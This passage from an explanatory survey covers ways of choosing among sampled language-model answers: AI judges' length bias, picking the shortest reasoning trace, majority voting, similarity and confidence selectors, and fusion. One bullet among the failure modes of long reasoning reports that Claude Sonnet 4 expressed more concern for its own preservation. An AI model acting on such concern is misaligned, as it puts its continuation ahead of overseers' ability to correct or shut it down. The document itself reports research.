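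The human preference doesn't explain every judge's bias. A judge that simply shared people's taste would have an accuracy gap near zero when scored against people's verdicts, but GPT-4o's gap in the image experiments was 33 points. Judges can also exaggerate a mild human preference. Soumik showed two people 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The test concerns formatting rather than length and involves only two people, but it compares people and judges on the same pairs, which is needed to address the objection.

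Whether people's preference for length is a bias depends on why they have it. If readers enjoy a longer story more, its length is part of its quality. If they vote for a long reply about the dog because it looks thorough, but never follow the advice, the vote overstates the reply's quality. We can't tell these cases apart from votes alone. Even if people are right to prefer longer replies on average, that preference would be wrong for some prompts. A student with an exam in the morning may want only the line about earplugs.

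Length bias matters most when answers are otherwise similar. In *AudioJudge* (2025), when people had rated two spoken answers as tied, every AI judge significantly favoured the longer one. The judges' ranking of different models still agreed closely with people's, partly because only about 20% of the pairs were ties. Best-of-n is more vulnerable to this bias because its candidates all come from one model and are often similar in quality.

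Length bias could lower the quality of the answer a judge picks. To estimate how much longer than average that answer would be, suppose quality and length are independent and normally distributed, and the judge's score is quality plus a bonus proportional to length. If the longer answer wins a share r of random pairs, the correlation between score and length is sin(π(r − ½)). Multiplying this by 2.34, the average maximum of 64 standard normal draws, gives the expected length of the best-of-64 pick in standard deviations above average.

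| Longer answer wins | Length of the best-of-64 pick | Quality of the best-of-64 pick |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | average | 2.34 |
| 56.5% (people's rate in *MTalk-Bench*) | +0.47 | 2.29 |
| 74% (the judges' rate for unadjusted summaries) | +1.60 | 1.71 |

The mild preference reduces the gain in quality by about 2% and the strong one by about 27%. In this model, the length bonus acts like random noise, so drawing more samples never lowers expected quality. If very long answers were worse, drawing more samples could lower it, because a rambling ten-page reply about the dog could be chosen for its length bonus alone, much like the reply with the invented noise law.

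## Choosing the shortest reasoning trace

A selector can also use length on purpose. Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. On maths and science questions, answers that follow short traces tend to be right more often than those that follow long ones. Keeping the answer with the shortest trace is therefore a usable rule that needs no reward model or judge. The rule ignores the length of the final answer, which can be two pages after a 300-token trace or one number after a 20,000-token trace.

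### Stopping when the first traces finish

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, turn this into a procedure called short-m@k:

1. Start k traces on the same question at the same time.
2. As soon as m of them have finished, stop the rest.
3. Return the most common answer among those m. In a tie, return the tied answer with the shortest trace.

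Suppose five traces would run to 4,000, 6,000, 7,000, 12,000 and 20,000 tokens and end in the answers 12, 15, 12, 15 and 15.

| Rule | Answer | Length of the last trace it waits for | Tokens written in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| short-1@5 | 12 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| short-3@5 | 12 | 7,000 | 31,000 |
| Majority vote over all five | 15 | 20,000 | 49,000 |

As k grows, a full vote gets slower because one of the traces is likely to be very long, while short-m@k gets faster because a bigger set is more likely to contain a few short ones. A user who can't run traces in parallel can run them one after another and abandon each one once it is longer than the m-th shortest so far.

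With m = 1, this is best-of-n with a score that goes up as the trace gets shorter. The earlier arithmetic about selection pressure applies, so the shortest of 20 traces is shorter than a newly sampled one about 95% of the time.

### Shortest, longest and random

Hassid and colleagues tested the rule on four open-weight models: LN-Super-49B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1-670B, and R1-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's traces. Each model attempted 90 problems from three maths contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025) and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, answering each question 20 times. The table shows how often the shortest trace, a random trace and the longest trace gave the right answer.

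| Model | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | GPQA: shortest | GPQA: random | GPQA: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

Nearly all of R1-670B's five-point gain on maths comes from one contest, HMMT, where choosing the shortest trace raised accuracy from 68.2% to 83.3%. It made almost no difference on the two AIME contests. Each contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

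The shortest trace did worse than a random one in four of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest loss was on AIME 2025, where QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with the shortest trace and 72.3% with a random one, a difference of fewer than two problems. The longest trace did worse than a random one in all 16 combinations, by 5 to 28 points. These results therefore support avoiding the longest trace more strongly than they support choosing the shortest.

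For this comparison, Hassid and colleagues left out traces that hadn't finished within the 32,768-token limit. Many of these traces were stuck in a loop. Leaving them out probably understates the benefit of choosing the shortest trace, since someone who picks at random will sometimes get one that never ends. But some of the unfinished traces might have reached a right answer with a higher limit, so the experiment doesn't measure how accurate very long reasoning can be.

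They also compared short-m@k with a majority vote over up to ten traces. Short-1@k did better than the vote when k was small, but for three of the four models it did worse when k was large. Short-3@k did better than the vote at nearly every k. On R1-670B, with about 100,000 thinking tokens per question, it beat the vote by roughly 4%.

Choosing the shortest of many traces takes more compute than generating one. R1-670B's shortest maths trace out of 20 averaged about 12,750 tokens, compared with about 18,950 for a random trace, so the answer arrives about a third sooner. But the other 19 traces run during that time too, which brings the total to about 255,000 tokens. The method saves compute only for someone who was going to draw many samples anyway.

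### The same rule on other models and tasks

Other researchers have found a similar pattern, with more exceptions. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared whole responses, including the working, from four models. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces was right 55.0% of the time on average. Its shortest response was right 66.7% of the time and its longest 36.7%. A majority vote was right 76.7% of the time, and for all four models it did at least as well as the shortest response.

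On GPQA Diamond, the shortest response beat the average one for two models and lost to it for the other two. The worst result was for Sky-T1, whose shortest responses were right 40.9% of the time and its average ones 50.0%. Sky-T1's responses ran to only about 900 tokens there, and right and wrong ones were almost equally long, so length carried hardly any information. (Guha and colleagues also report majority votes of 25% to 30% on this benchmark. That is close to guessing and far below a single average response, so something probably went wrong in counting the votes.)

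*The Virtues of Brevity*, by Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), covers the largest set of contest problems. They drew five answers to each of 400 AIME questions from three models. Taking the shortest raised accuracy by three to four points over an average attempt, and came within one point of a majority vote for every model. It also works with only two samples, when a vote can't break a tie. But the questions go back to 1983, so the models may have seen many of them in training.

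Dinardi and colleagues also tested programming tasks, where voting doesn't work because, as with essays, the answers rarely match exactly. Choosing the shortest trace helped much less on code than on maths. It raised the score by 2.7 points with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.9 with Qwen3-32B, and lowered it by 0.3 with Grok-3-mini.

Hassid and colleagues also ran their comparison on two smaller models. Together, the three studies cover 38 combinations of model and benchmark. The shortest trace beat an average one in 30 of them, and the longest never did. Some models and benchmarks appear in more than one study, so these aren't 38 independent tests, but the advantage of the shortest trace is clear enough.

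How well the rule compares with voting depends heavily on the task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) used the shortest trace as a baseline for a new selector, a second model that learns to reconstruct the working from the question and the answer. The selector favours samples whose working looks probable given their answer. The test used 32 samples per question from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong sample.

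| Rule | Countdown | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest trace | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |

In Countdown, a model must combine four given numbers to reach a target number. A model that can't find a solution keeps trying combinations, so a long trace often means the search is failing. Grade-school maths involves less searching, and a model that misreads a question can reach a wrong answer in two lines.

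### Traces that are too short

Picking the shortest of many traces can lower accuracy. In the tests by Hassid and colleagues, QwQ-32B's accuracy under short-1@k fell slightly at larger values of k. Korman also tried a rule that returns the first trace under a length limit. On Countdown, with a limit that took about eight draws on average, this rule was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the shortest of all 32 traces. The gap is small, but it was measured on nearly 3,500 questions.

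*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports the same pattern in more detail. It ranks ten answers to each question by length and plots the accuracy at each rank. The shortest answer was right on more than 60% of questions, but accuracy rose and then fell as the answers got longer.

In some of the very shortest traces, the model skipped a step it needed, so selecting too strongly for shortness can make results worse, just as selecting too strongly for a reward model's score can. Short-3@k gives some protection because the next two shortest traces can outvote one that skipped a step if they agree on an answer.

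### Why harder questions still need longer traces

These results are compatible with the well-established finding that models solve harder problems when they reason for longer, because that finding compares different questions, while these results compare traces on the same question. Hassid and colleagues divided the maths problems into three equal groups by how often each model solved them, and measured the average trace length in tokens.

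| Problems | R1-32B, right answers | R1-32B, wrong answers | R1-670B, right answers | R1-670B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 4,900 | 13,700 | 13,000 | none |
| Middle third | 10,900 | 17,300 | 15,300 | 20,900 |
| Hardest third | 14,400 | 15,800 | 23,000 | 31,700 |

Right answers take more tokens as problems get harder, and at each level of difficulty wrong answers take more tokens than right ones. For R1-32B, right answers to hard problems and wrong answers to easy ones both take about 14,000 tokens. We can therefore infer little about whether an answer is right from the length of its trace unless we know which question it answers.

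Even these groups mix easier and harder problems, which can make longer traces look more error-prone when length doesn't predict error on any single problem. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On the easy question, every trace takes 2,000 tokens and nine answers are right. On the hard question, every trace takes 10,000 tokens and two answers are right. Right answers then average about 3,500 tokens and wrong ones about 9,100, but length can't help choose between traces on the same question because they are all equally long.

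Many published comparisons of right and wrong answers don't separate length from difficulty. Guha and colleagues report that on AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's right responses averaged 7,817 tokens and its wrong ones 18,198. Some of that gap arises because most of the wrong answers come from harder problems, which also take more tokens. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a median of about 2,100 reasoning tokens for right answers to its harder questions and 2,700 for wrong ones, and warns that a hard question can both take more tokens and be answered wrongly.

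Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, removed this effect. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, on 300 contest maths questions and on GPQA Diamond. They subtracted the average length for each question from the length of each trace, and did the same with correctness, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Then they correlated the two remainders. In the made-up example, every length remainder is zero, so this method would find no correlation. In the real data, shorter traces were more likely to be right for most of the models on both sets of questions. On maths, the link was clearest for hard questions. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces.

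The pattern is less clear on science questions. In the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, Hassid and colleagues found that right traces were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer for all four models. Lucky guesses may partly explain this, because the questions are multiple-choice and guesses make up a larger share of the right answers when a model rarely solves the question.

Trace lengths aren't comparable across models either. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) examines 105 cases in which a Llama model failed a logic problem and a larger Qwen model solved it. The wrong traces were about half as long as the right ones. Some models write less than others, so anyone who pools samples from several models should compare lengths only within each model.

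### What goes wrong in a long trace

Extra reasoning may cause errors, or attempts that are already going badly may run longer and end in wrong answers. A selector works equally well in both cases, because it needs only a link between length and error. The cause matters to anyone who wants to shorten the model's reasoning, since cutting a trace short improves the answer only if the extra text was causing errors.

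Abandoned attempts may be one reason longer traces are more often wrong. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of steps and mark those belonging to approaches the model tried and gave up. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps marked this way. Among traces for the same question, a lower fraction was associated with right answers for all ten models on both sets, a more consistent pattern than the one for length. When the researchers used the fraction to choose among 64 traces on AIME 2025, accuracy was roughly 5% to 13% above a random pick. Choosing the shortest trace brought smaller gains, and none for gpt-oss-120b. However, computing the fraction requires another model to read every trace in full, while choosing by length only requires counting tokens.

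This selection test is not causal evidence, though Feng and colleagues call it that. Choosing among finished traces doesn't change them, so a trait that accompanies errors without causing them would also pass the test.

In a more informative experiment, they edited 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b. They found the first and last failed branch in each trace. For each branch, they cut the trace off where the branch ended, then made one version without the branch and another with a short summary in its place. The model continued from each version eight times. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

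| Version | R1, first branch | R1, last branch | gpt-oss-120b, first branch | gpt-oss-120b, last branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch kept | 20.9% | 9.7% | 28.1% | 16.5% |
| Branch summarised | 28.1% | 22.6% | 29.5% | 25.2% |
| Branch removed | 29.4% | 23.8% | 36.4% | 27.3% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches push later steps in the wrong direction even after the model has backed out of them.

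Some of that gain would probably have appeared whatever text was deleted, because every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer, and going back to an earlier point removes some of the errors on average. A useful control would be to delete equally long stretches of successful steps from the same traces. The results with summaries are better evidence that the failed branch itself does harm. For R1, summarizing the failed attempt helped nearly as much as removing it, so the harm seems to come much more from having the full attempt in the context than from the information that it failed. But after gpt-oss-120b's first failed branch, the summary recovered only about 1.5 of the 8.4 points.

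Hassid and colleagues also found that wrong answers tended to follow traces with more words such as "but", "wait" and "however", which often mark a change of direction. R1-32B's maths traces averaged 95 such words when the answer was right and 352 when it was wrong. Long traces have more room for these words, so the researchers also compared traces of similar length. Among R1-32B's traces of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, right ones averaged 171 and wrong ones 279. The other models showed the same pattern in almost every comparison, except R1-670B on maths, where right traces often had slightly more.

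A change of direction can also correct a mistake. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) follow the word "Wait" through a single trace. Near the start, the model wrote "Wait" and corrected a misreading. More than a thousand tokens later, it wrote "Wait" again and reopened a step it had already confirmed, which used about 700 tokens. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers forced models to continue reasoning. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and some models that had found the right answer abandoned it while checking.

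### Answers settled early

A trace can also be long because the model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this by stopping the reasoning after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. The last sentence at which this forced answer changes marks the point where the model has settled.

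On average across models and tasks, about half of the reasoning came after that point. On much harder questions, including AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, the share was between 32% and 67%. The earlier reasoning mattered more on some tasks than on others. With Qwen3-4B, the forced answer never changed on 59% of multiple-choice questions, compared with only 19% of maths questions with numerical answers.

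Early settling explains why traces are longer than necessary, but not why longer traces are wrong more often. If a model settled on an answer and then added a random amount of explanation, the shortest trace would be no more likely to be correct than any other. For longer traces to be wrong more often, the model must also tend to write more after settling on a wrong answer than after settling on a right one.

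Dinardi and colleagues suggest that this happens because some training methods spread the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so a model that can detect that it is probably failing does better by writing more. In support, they show that when two correct solutions to the same problem differ in length, the longer one has more expressions of doubt per hundred words in 58% to 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak because their list of such expressions includes "if", "but" and "suppose", which are ordinary words in a proof.

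### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Testing whether length itself does harm requires varying it. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, using tasks they designed to induce errors. "Inverse scaling" here means that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. In one version of each test, they asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning, from none to several thousand tokens. In the other, they let the model decide how much to reason, drew five answers per question and ranked them by length.

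They describe five ways in which longer reasoning went wrong:

- Claude models relied more and more on irrelevant details in the prompt.
- OpenAI's o-series models resisted such details, but they overcomplicated easy questions that were worded like famous puzzles.
- When predicting from data, models moved from sensible assumptions to features that only seemed relevant. A few worked examples mostly corrected this.
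- All the models had trouble keeping track of logic puzzles with many linked clues.
- Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation.

In the simplest task, the model reads that someone has fruits such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must count the fruits. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but was right only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. Accuracy fell even when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. They tried every amount on the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the drop, and the extra reasoning must have done some harm.

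DeepSeek-R1 behaved differently. With five irrelevant statements, its accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest traces to 30% on its longest when it chose the length itself, but it didn't fall this way when the researchers asked for more reasoning. The contrast is sharper for o3-mini on the logic puzzles. It did better when asked to think for longer, yet among its own answers to the same puzzle, the longer ones were worse. In these cases, a long trace looks like a sign that the model is struggling, so picking the shortest trace would help even though telling the model to think less might not.

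Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, where accuracy stayed high. Their results show that the effect is possible, but not that it is common. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeats the five-answer version on other tasks. Without distracting text, longer traces were less accurate on BBQ, a test of social bias, and on a set of hard reasoning problems. They were more accurate on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and on simulated customer service for a shop. With misleading documents added to the prompt, longer traces were less accurate on all four benchmarks with every model.

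Choosing the shortest trace would therefore have made results worse on two of the four tasks with clean prompts. Both tasks involve gathering and combining information, so a short trace may mean the model stopped too soon. The experiment didn't control trace length, so it can't show whether longer reasoning caused errors or was only a sign that the model was having trouble.

### Advice, essays and stories

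The accuracy figures for these rules all come from tasks with an answer key, a set of tests or some other fixed criterion, so they are not evidence that the shortest essay, or the essay with the shortest reasoning trace, is the best. The two rules can also pick different replies. In the barking dog example, the shortest reply is the one about earplugs, but any of the four replies could have the shortest trace.

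The explanations for the maths results apply only partly to tasks without a checkable answer. A long trace on a contest problem often means that the model hasn't found the answer. If a user asks for advice about a noisy neighbour, a long trace might mean that the model went back and forth over a noise law it recalled only partly, and a shorter trace would then be safer. It might equally mean that the model considered whether the user had already spoken to the neighbour, which could improve the advice. A story has no answer to find, and a long trace in which the model rejects two dull plots before writing a third may lead to a better story.

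Datta and colleagues included one kind of output without a single right answer, the search query a model writes before looking something up. They trained a small detector to stop the reasoning once further reasoning seemed unlikely to change the result. Stopping about 100 tokens early left Qwen3-4B's queries almost identical in meaning to the ones it would have written after its full reasoning. But they didn't run the searches, so they don't know whether either version would have found what the user needed.

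## Choosing among free-text answers by agreement or confidence

Another way to choose an answer without a reward model is to measure how much the samples agree. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer, and short-m@k applies it to the first few traces to finish. Voting doesn't work directly on prose, where exact matches are rare, so some methods compare the wording or meaning of whole answers, and others use the model's own confidence. The gains on open-ended text have been small so far, and the evidence about why is mixed.

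### When the majority is right

Voting works well when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gets each of two questions right 40% of the time, and we sample enough answers for the vote shares to settle. On the first question, its mistakes are spread evenly over six different answers, so each gets about 10% of the votes and the right answer wins. On the second, it always makes the same mistake, so that wrong answer wins with about 60%.

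| Samples | Vote is right, mistakes scattered | Vote is right, mistakes identical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 32% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% |

The right answer wins the vote if it is more common than any other answer, even if it gets less than half of the votes. If a wrong answer is the most common, extra samples make the vote more likely to pick it. As the number of samples grows, accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling and find that voting reaches it within a few dozen samples. Further samples keep raising the chance that the pool contains a right answer, but they don't make the vote more accurate.

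Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, measured how well a vote count predicts correctness. They had small models answer grade-school maths questions four times each. An answer with one vote out of four was right 9.7% of the time, an answer with two votes 51.1%, and an answer with three votes 77.8%. On much harder problems from Indian engineering entrance exams, even unanimous answers were wrong 46.2% of the time.

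### Agreement without matching words

Universal self-consistency extends voting to prose by giving the model a numbered list of all the samples and asking which one is most consistent with the others. This works on any kind of text, but it makes the model a judge of its own answers, and the prompt can get very long. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, cut each answer to 800 characters so that 64 would fit.

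Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, count shared words instead, so their method needs no further calls to a model:

1. For each pair of answers, compute the share of their distinct words that appear in both. Do the same for two-word and three-word phrases, and add the three shares. The result is the pair's similarity, A, which lies between 0 and 3.
2. Give each answer i a number uᵢ so that the sum of Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)² over all pairs is as small as possible. The numbers must add up to zero and their squares to one, which rules out giving every answer the same number. Similar answers get similar numbers, so splitting the answers at zero separates two groups that have little in common.
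3. Add up the similarities between the two groups. Divide this by the sum of one group's similarities to all the answers, using the group with the smaller sum. If the ratio is below 0.8, keep the group with more answers and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, undo the last split and return the answer with the highest total similarity to the rest of the group.

Shared words are a crude measure of similarity in meaning. By this formula, "Talk to your neighbour" has a similarity of 2.22 to "Never talk to your neighbour" and zero to "Speak with the people next door". Choi and Li acknowledge that their method can miss paraphrases, though longer answers on the same topic usually share some words.

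Tests of the method used 16 samples per prompt. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person.

| Rule | News summaries (ROUGE-1) | Programs that pass their tests | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 32.95 | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| ModeX | 34.28 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-certainty | 32.29 | 55.5% | 67.0% |
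| Reward model | 33.46 | not reported | 82.0% |

Code and maths have checkable answers, though Choi and Li describe all three tasks as open-ended. Only the summarisation task produces prose, and ROUGE may favour ModeX there. A summary that shares many words with 15 others probably uses the obvious words for the story, and the reference probably uses them too. Readers might still prefer the reward model's choice.

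Ahmed and Elafifi use semantic cluster voting, which compares meanings more directly. A small separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method then merges the closest answers into groups, and the closest groups into larger ones. It stops just before the merge that would require the biggest jump in distance. It then takes the largest group and returns the answer with the highest average similarity to the others in it.

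### Using the model's own confidence

Confidence needs no comparison between answers, only the model's own token probabilities. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, score an answer by how far these probabilities are from being equal. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model gives token j probability pⱼ, the self-certainty at that position is

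−(1/V) × Σⱼ log(V·pⱼ),

and the answer's score is the average over all positions. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.12, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. Equal probabilities give zero. The average token probability from the barking dog example counts only the tokens the model actually wrote, whereas self-certainty also takes into account the ones it rejected.

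Kang and colleagues report that self-certainty keeps improving results on reasoning tasks as the number of samples grows, much as reward models do, and that it also works on open-ended tasks. In the ModeX experiments, however, choosing by self-certainty did worse than a single sample on every measure, including all four measures of summary quality, for both Qwen and Llama models. It isn't clear that this was a fair test, because Choi and Li describe their version as choosing the answer with the lowest negative log-likelihood. That is a different quantity from self-certainty, since it depends only on the tokens written.

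Newer measures use the timing of the model's uncertainty or adjust for answer length. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) locates the stretches of an answer where the next token is hard to predict and favours answers where these stretches come early, since the model then seems to explore first and settle later. The paper reports steady gains with models from 14 billion to 480 billion parameters. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) proposes a length-adjusted measure of uncertainty for fields such as healthcare and engineering design, where checking an answer is expensive.

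With any formula for confidence, a high score may reflect stock phrases, as in the reply that offers only sympathy about the dog. Favoring answers that are uncertain early on makes sense for solving a problem, but it would count against a story with a surprising ending.

### Voting on 250 prompts

Ahmed and Elafifi ran the most direct test of agreement on open-ended text. Their 250 prompts included 120 open-ended ones, such as brainstorming and creative writing, 80 questions whose known answers take a few sentences, and 50 maths problems. Three small models, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters, wrote 64 answers to every prompt. GPT-4o mini graded the selected prose answers from 1 to 10, and a program checked the maths.

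The table compares a single sample with semantic cluster voting, averaged over two runs of the experiment.

| Model | Maths | Open-ended prompts | Questions with prose answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% → 74% | 7.62 → 7.91 | 6.36 → 6.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% → 52% | 7.83 → 8.12 | 5.79 → 5.92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% → 29% | 7.92 → 8.10 | 6.21 → 6.54 |

Voting raised maths accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points but never raised the open-ended score by more than 0.30 points. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because each is the best result from six different numbers of samples and is therefore partly luck. In the main Qwen run, the open-ended gain was distinguishable from zero only with all 64 samples (0.24 points, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.44). A larger test with 200 maths problems confirmed a gain in maths accuracy, from 59% to 67.5%.

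On the questions with prose answers, Qwen's gain was indistinguishable from zero at every number of samples. Nearly all of these questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. If most of a model's samples repeat the same misconception, voting will select it.

Universal self-consistency gave inconsistent results. With Qwen, it raised the open-ended score by 0.33 points with eight samples but left it unchanged with 64, and it lowered maths accuracy by 12 points with 16 samples. Using up to 4,000 characters of each answer didn't help on the open-ended prompts.

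Ahmed and Elafifi also tried picking the longest answer. This scored 64% on maths, 7.69 on the open-ended prompts and 6.26 on the other questions, exactly the same as a single sample each time. The most likely explanation is that these scores, too, are the best across different numbers of samples, including one, where every rule returns the same answer. If so, picking the longest answer never beat a single sample and may often have been worse. Either way, there is no sign that the judge rewarded length for its own sake.

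### Samples that all mean the same thing

Ahmed and Elafifi's proposed explanation is that the open-ended samples were too similar for a vote to matter. All 64 of Qwen's answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in the factors they listed, and 98% fell into one group. Across the open-ended prompts, the largest group held a median of 97% of the answers.

They attribute this to instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before that training, the same Qwen model had a median share of 0.38. A 7-billion-parameter version had a share of 1.00 after the training. A larger model therefore didn't bring the variety back, although this check used just 20 prompts.

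The figures 0.97 and 0.38 are less directly comparable than they look. Ahmed and Elafifi say both come from eight samples per prompt, but a median of 0.97 is impossible with eight samples, because every share would be a multiple of one eighth. A share of 62 out of 64 would round to 0.97. In a separate test on 40 prompts, with eight samples from each model, the shares were 1.00 after instruction tuning and 0.75 before. The samples did become more alike, but perhaps by much less than the difference between 0.38 and 0.97.

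Instruction tuning also affects the quality of answers, not only their variety. The untuned model, which received its prompts as plain text to continue, without the chat format, averaged 5.53 points, against 7.75 for the tuned model. Voting raised the untuned model's score to 6.20, still far below a single answer from the tuned model. The gain of 0.67 is more than twice the largest gain for a tuned model, as one would expect if voting needs variety, but with 40 prompts the uncertainty is large.

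Raising the temperature is a cleaner test because it changes the variety of one model's answers without retraining. At a temperature of 1.5 instead of 1, Qwen's answers varied more, but a single answer scored 0.81 points lower. Voting recovered only 0.17 points, so the final result was 0.64 points worse than a single sample at the normal temperature. Variety from sampling at different temperatures may be more useful on reasoning problems, because *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* reports that a model solves different subsets of them at different temperatures.

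"The same meaning" is also a rough category. For someone deciding whether to buy a horse, an answer that mentions the cost of stabling could be far more useful than one that doesn't, even if both have the same structure and nearly the same embedding. Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their measure mixes form with content and therefore overstates how similar the content is.

They argue that the samples, not the selection rule, limit the result, because dropping the clustering and returning the answer closest to all the others made no difference. But that is also an agreement rule, and both rules favor typical answers. Finding out whether the pool contained a much better answer would require grading all 64 candidates, and the experiment graded only the selected ones.

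The grades also have limits. A second judge's rankings of 480 of the answers correlated only moderately with the first judge's (0.60). On another 100 answers, the first judge's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the average ratings of two of the researchers. Those 100 answers ranged from very good to very bad, so this doesn't show that the judge can distinguish among 64 decent replies to the same prompt. All the open-ended prompts come from one collection, and all three models date from 2024.

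### Better answers that selectors miss

Evidence from a much larger model suggests that open-ended pools do contain better answers. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work by further training the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. They tested several ways of using extra computing power on open-ended tasks, following a framework from *Test-Time Scaling in the Wild* (Romano, Raj, Parker and Giofrè, 2026). The framework separates exploration, producing a pool with good candidates in it, from exploitation, turning that pool into one final answer.

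Exploration worked, in that the best candidate in the pool kept improving as the model wrote more candidates. To measure exploitation, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the quality gap between an average candidate and the best one each method recovered. Choosing by reward model recovered only about 15% of the gap, because the reward models' scores correlated weakly with quality.

Fusion, in which the model reads several candidates and writes a new answer from them, did better, at about 40%. The new answer can beat every candidate in the pool because it can combine their strengths. For the barking dog, it could combine the advice to keep a log with the reminder that the neighbour may be out at six and not know about the noise. In the standard setup, the model wrote three candidates and then the fused answer, which improved scores on eight groups of benchmarks by 1.4 to 8.8 points.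 Doubling the budget brought no further gain on four of the five groups where the researchers tried it.

Ahmed and Elafifi attribute the limit to the samples, while the Thomson experiments point to the step that uses them. Both could be right, because Ahmed and Elafifi measured whether answers have similar meanings, and Chen and colleagues measured whether some are better than others. Ten legal memos can reach the same conclusion with the same structure, while only one mentions the exception that decides the case. An embedding might put all ten in one group, but a grader with a list of required points would prefer the one with the exception.

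The tasks and models also differ. An answer to a professional legal or tax question can miss many things that a grader can identify, whereas a brainstorming request may have hundreds of equally acceptable answers. Answers from a model with 397 billion parameters may vary in more useful ways than answers from one with 3 billion, but nobody has run both measurements on the same pool, so the effect of size is unknown.

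Some of the apparent improvement in the best candidate could also be noise in the grades, since the highest of many noisy scores overstates quality. If a judge's scores for 16 equally good answers vary at random with a standard deviation of half a point, the top-scoring one will seem about 0.9 points better than average, and no selector could recover that difference. One way to check is to have two independent graders score every candidate, pick the best by one grader's scores, and see how highly the other grader scored it.

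### When a checker should overrule the vote

Reward models did poorly in the Thomson experiments, but a good enough checker can beat a vote. Agrawal and colleagues worked out how good it has to be. They gave a checker the different answers that a small model had produced in four attempts at a maths problem, without the vote counts. The checker could approve an answer or reject them all, in which case the majority answer stood. The small model checked its own work in one version, and a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, checked it in another.

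| Rule | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | Entrance exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Universal self-consistency | 89.3% | 56.8% | 22.0% |
| Small model checks itself | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Larger model, structured check | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Larger model, free-form check | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Perfect pick | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

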